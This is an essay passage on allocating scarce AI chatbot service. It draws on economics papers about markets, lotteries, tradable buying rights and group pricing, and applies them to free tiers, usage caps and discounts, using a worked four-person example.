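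*Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources* (Condorelli, 2013) considers an organisation that wants to give scarce objects to people with certain traits, but can learn only what people would pay. If people who would pay more tend to have the traits, it should sell the objects. If they tend to lack them, it does best to ignore bids and use a lottery, or a priority list based on facts it can see. It must then also ban resale, because otherwise the high bidders will buy the objects from the recipients.

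One of his examples is a flu vaccine, which does the most good for people who meet many others at work. They tend to earn less and so offer less for it. But he also stresses that a market can be right even when the aim has nothing to do with profit or people's own satisfaction. An organisation that wanted only to help people facing eviction might still do best by charging a little, if they are willing to pay more than other users.

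*Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) adds sellers and looks for the rules that best balance efficiency and redistribution. An earlier version (2018) finds that, under its main assumptions, a low, rationed price for buyers is never the best way to help poor buyers. Those who buy are mostly people who can spare the money, so a cash payment reaches the poorest people, whom a low price would miss.

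That changes if the organiser can't pay cash to everybody. If a company sent $10 to anyone who opened an account, people would soon open many accounts to collect the money. Dworczak and colleagues find that rationing can be the best choice in such cases, because the organiser has almost no other way to help buyers. A chatbot company that wants to help its poorer users is in roughly this position.

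In *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023) consider an organisation with a fixed supply of goods of varying quality, and ask how much it should give away while budgets remain unequal. Giving some away makes sense in two situations.

1. The organisation can identify a needy group but can't pay its members cash, and everyone in the group would pay at least something for the good.
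2. Within a group, people who would pay less are much needier than people who would pay more.

Even then, in their worked example, the organisation should give away at most about 20% of its goods and sell the rest when a dollar of revenue does as much good as a dollar given to the average member of the group. When revenue does twice as much good, the limit falls to about 10%. They conclude that selling is best in many and perhaps most settings, including for most affordable everyday goods.

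These limits assume that the money goes somewhere useful, so a company whose receipts go to well-off shareholders has a weaker case for relying on them. For such a company, the first situation described by Akbarpour and colleagues matters more. Its last requirement is that everyone would pay something for the good. Housing and basic medical care clearly meet this requirement, but it is much less clear that chatbots do, since most people have never paid for one.

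### Rights that people can sell

An organisation can also hand out the right to buy. Loebl, Jedličková and Černý (2025), in *Market Equilibria With Buying Rights*, study a scheme that grew out of work on the Covid-19 pandemic. In each round an authority gives buyers rights that add up to the whole supply. Buyers need a right for each unit they buy, and they can sell the rights they don't use.

Suppose the four people each receive a right to half a unit, and the company charges 1.5 per unit for the service. The two rich people still get the units, but each has to buy half a right from a poor person. A whole right sells for 2, which together with the company's charge keeps the full price of a unit at 3.5. Each poor person gets 1 without anyone having to collect a tax. That 1 is worth 4 to them, and the total is 20 instead of 14. If the company gave the service away, the rights would sell for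 3.5 and the total would be 24.5, the same as if it had sold the units and shared the money.

Loebl and colleagues find that with tradable rights a buyer gets at least half of their fair share, while in a free market a buyer can get none of it. For example, a buyer with ten rights and no money can sell five of them and use the money to buy five units, if a right costs at least as much as a unit. Their model assumes buyers with plenty of money, such as hospitals, so the result may not hold for tenants.

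In *Distribution through Repeated Market with Buying Rights* (2025), buying rights expire at the end of each round but the money from selling them doesn't, so poorer buyers' finances gradually improve as they sell rights round after round. Loebl and colleagues also consider a stricter version, in which people can spend this money only on the same good in later rounds.

Che, Gale and Kim (2012) show in *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents* that when buyers are short of cash, handing out a good at random and allowing resale can do better than a competitive market. The best scheme they find offers the good at a discount by lottery and pays cash to people who don't claim it, so that those who care little about it stay out.

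Weitzman objects to all such schemes because the people who need the good most may sell their rights and still go without it. That is true of the four people above. It may be less true of Maria, who would bid only $20 for a block of compute but would refuse $50 for one she already owned. If she were given a right to a block, she would probably keep it and have her lease checked.

### Free accounts, caps and discounts

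AI companies already do several of these things. Both free and paid accounts have usage limits. In 2025 OpenAI gave college students in the United States and Canada two free months of its standard paid plan. That August it launched a cheaper plan in India, ChatGPT Go, at 399 rupees a month (less than $5), compared with 1,999 rupees for the standard plan. It also sells software developers faster "priority" processing for more money and slower "flex" processing for less.

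These policies can be compared in the example of the four people, if each of them stands for a large group.

| What the company does | Who gets the units | Total if rich owners keep the receipts | Total if all four share the receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells both at 3.5 | Both rich people | 14 | 24.5 |
| Gives both away by lottery | Anyone, with even odds | 16 | 16 |
| Sells one at 6 and gives the other away by lottery | The rich person who gains 10, and one of the other three | 17.3 | 26.3 |
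| Charges rich people 5 and poor people 2 | The people who gain 10 and 12 | 16 | 26.5 |

Selling one unit and giving the other away by lottery amounts to a free tier with paid priority. The rich person who gains 10 will pay 6 for a guaranteed unit, because a one-in-three chance of the free one is worth only 3.3 to them. Nobody else will pay that much. This does better than the single price no matter where the money goes.

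Charging by group works like a student or regional price. The company takes in 7, as it would at a single price of 3.5, but the units go to the people who benefit most. The company needs a visible sign of who is poor, and a student card or a person's country is a rough one because, for example, some students come from rich families.

Companies have a selfish reason to charge by group. At a single price, the company could earn at most 10, by selling one unit. It could earn 13 by charging rich people 10 and poor people 3. The same two people would get the units as at prices of 5 and 2, but neither would be better off than without the service.

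*Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024) models a regulator who assigns customers to groups and a seller who sets the prices. Suppose there are 100 customers and no running costs, and 30 customers would pay at most 1, 40 at most 2 and 30 at most 3. At a single price, the seller charges 2 and shuts out the poorest 30. If the regulator groups those 30 separately, the seller charges them 1 and everyone else 2. The regulator can also move up to 25 of the middle customers into the cheap group without changing either price. If it moves 26, the seller earns more by charging the remaining customers 3. Extending a student discount to too many people can therefore raise the price for everyone else.

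Akbarpour and colleagues suggest that if an organisation can verify who belongs to a needy group and gives that group goods for free, the goods should usually be of middling quality. The best goods should go to buyers who will pay a lot, and the worst to the low end of the paying market. By this reasoning, a company that gives verified students its weakest model should usually give them a mid-range one instead.

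A free service can also raise the price for everyone else. Mekonnen's *Luck Out or Outpay?* (2026) studies a company whose only rival is a free public service with limited places. Suppose 100 people value the service at 1, 200 at 4 and 100 at 11. Without the free service, the company charges 4, and its customers gain 700 in total. A government then opens a free service with 100 places for the people who were shut out. The 200 middle customers, who gained nothing by paying 4, join the queue too. The company stops serving them and raises its price to 7.33, and 300 people compete for the 100 free places. The total gain to users falls to 667.

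The company benefits from the queue because a crowded free service makes a guaranteed one worth more. Mekonnen finds that this effect weakens as more companies compete and disappears when there are very many. In the model, which isn't about AI, a government runs the free service. But a company that runs both a free tier and a paid tier has the same motive to keep the free one slow, and it can slow that tier itself.

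A cheap AI plan with a usage cap resembles India's ration shops, which sell each household a limited quantity of some goods at a low fixed price. *Can Rationing Increase Welfare?* concludes that a government interested only in efficiency would never run such shops, but one that also cared about redistribution and insurance might, especially for necessities with unstable prices. A capped plan with a fixed monthly price also insures its users against price swings. If Meta auctioned all its compute, the price of having its AI check a lease could triple on a busy evening, but a customer with a fixed allowance would pay no more than usual.

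### What a company may decide by itself

No company can leave the allocation of AI service entirely to the market. The company behind Maria's free chatbot decided that it would stop after five exchanges, and OpenAI had to write its order of priority. Which of these decisions can a private firm fairly make without consulting anyone?

A company can fairly decide how much free use to allow and when people can use it, because neither decision requires judging anyone's request. The timing may matter more than the amount. An allowance of five exchanges every few hours suits someone who asks small questions all month. If people could use the same total in one night, Maria could finish her answer to the eviction notice, and she would decide when to use her allowance. This would cost the company more if everybody used theirs on the same evening, so it might reasonably slow the service at the busiest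 hours. But it would let people in trouble get a lot of help at once, which a small paid plan can't.

A company can also offer discounts based on public facts, such as the country where a customer lives. It should publish the rules, because people can't complain about an order of priority they haven't seen.

Ranking individual requests is much harder to justify, because the company would take on the central planning that prices were meant to replace. Users would also soon learn to misdescribe their requests to get priority. A company can avoid most of these problems by giving accounts to legal aid offices and tenants' organisations, which already check who needs help and answer to somebody other than the company.

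An AI company could also follow Kaplow and Shavell's advice privately by selling at the market price and giving the money to poor people. In the four-person example, this does more good than any other policy, as long as the company gives away most of what it earns. If it gave away 5% of its receipts in equal shares, the total would rise only from 14 to about 14.5, which is less than the lottery achieves. A free tier is less efficient than cash, but companies do provide free tiers.

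A company acting alone can't do much about contests. If it capped the legal work it sold to Maria's landlord, he could buy the rest from a competitor, and the company would lose the sale without helping her. A court or legislature would have to set any limit on how much either side may spend on AI in an eviction case.
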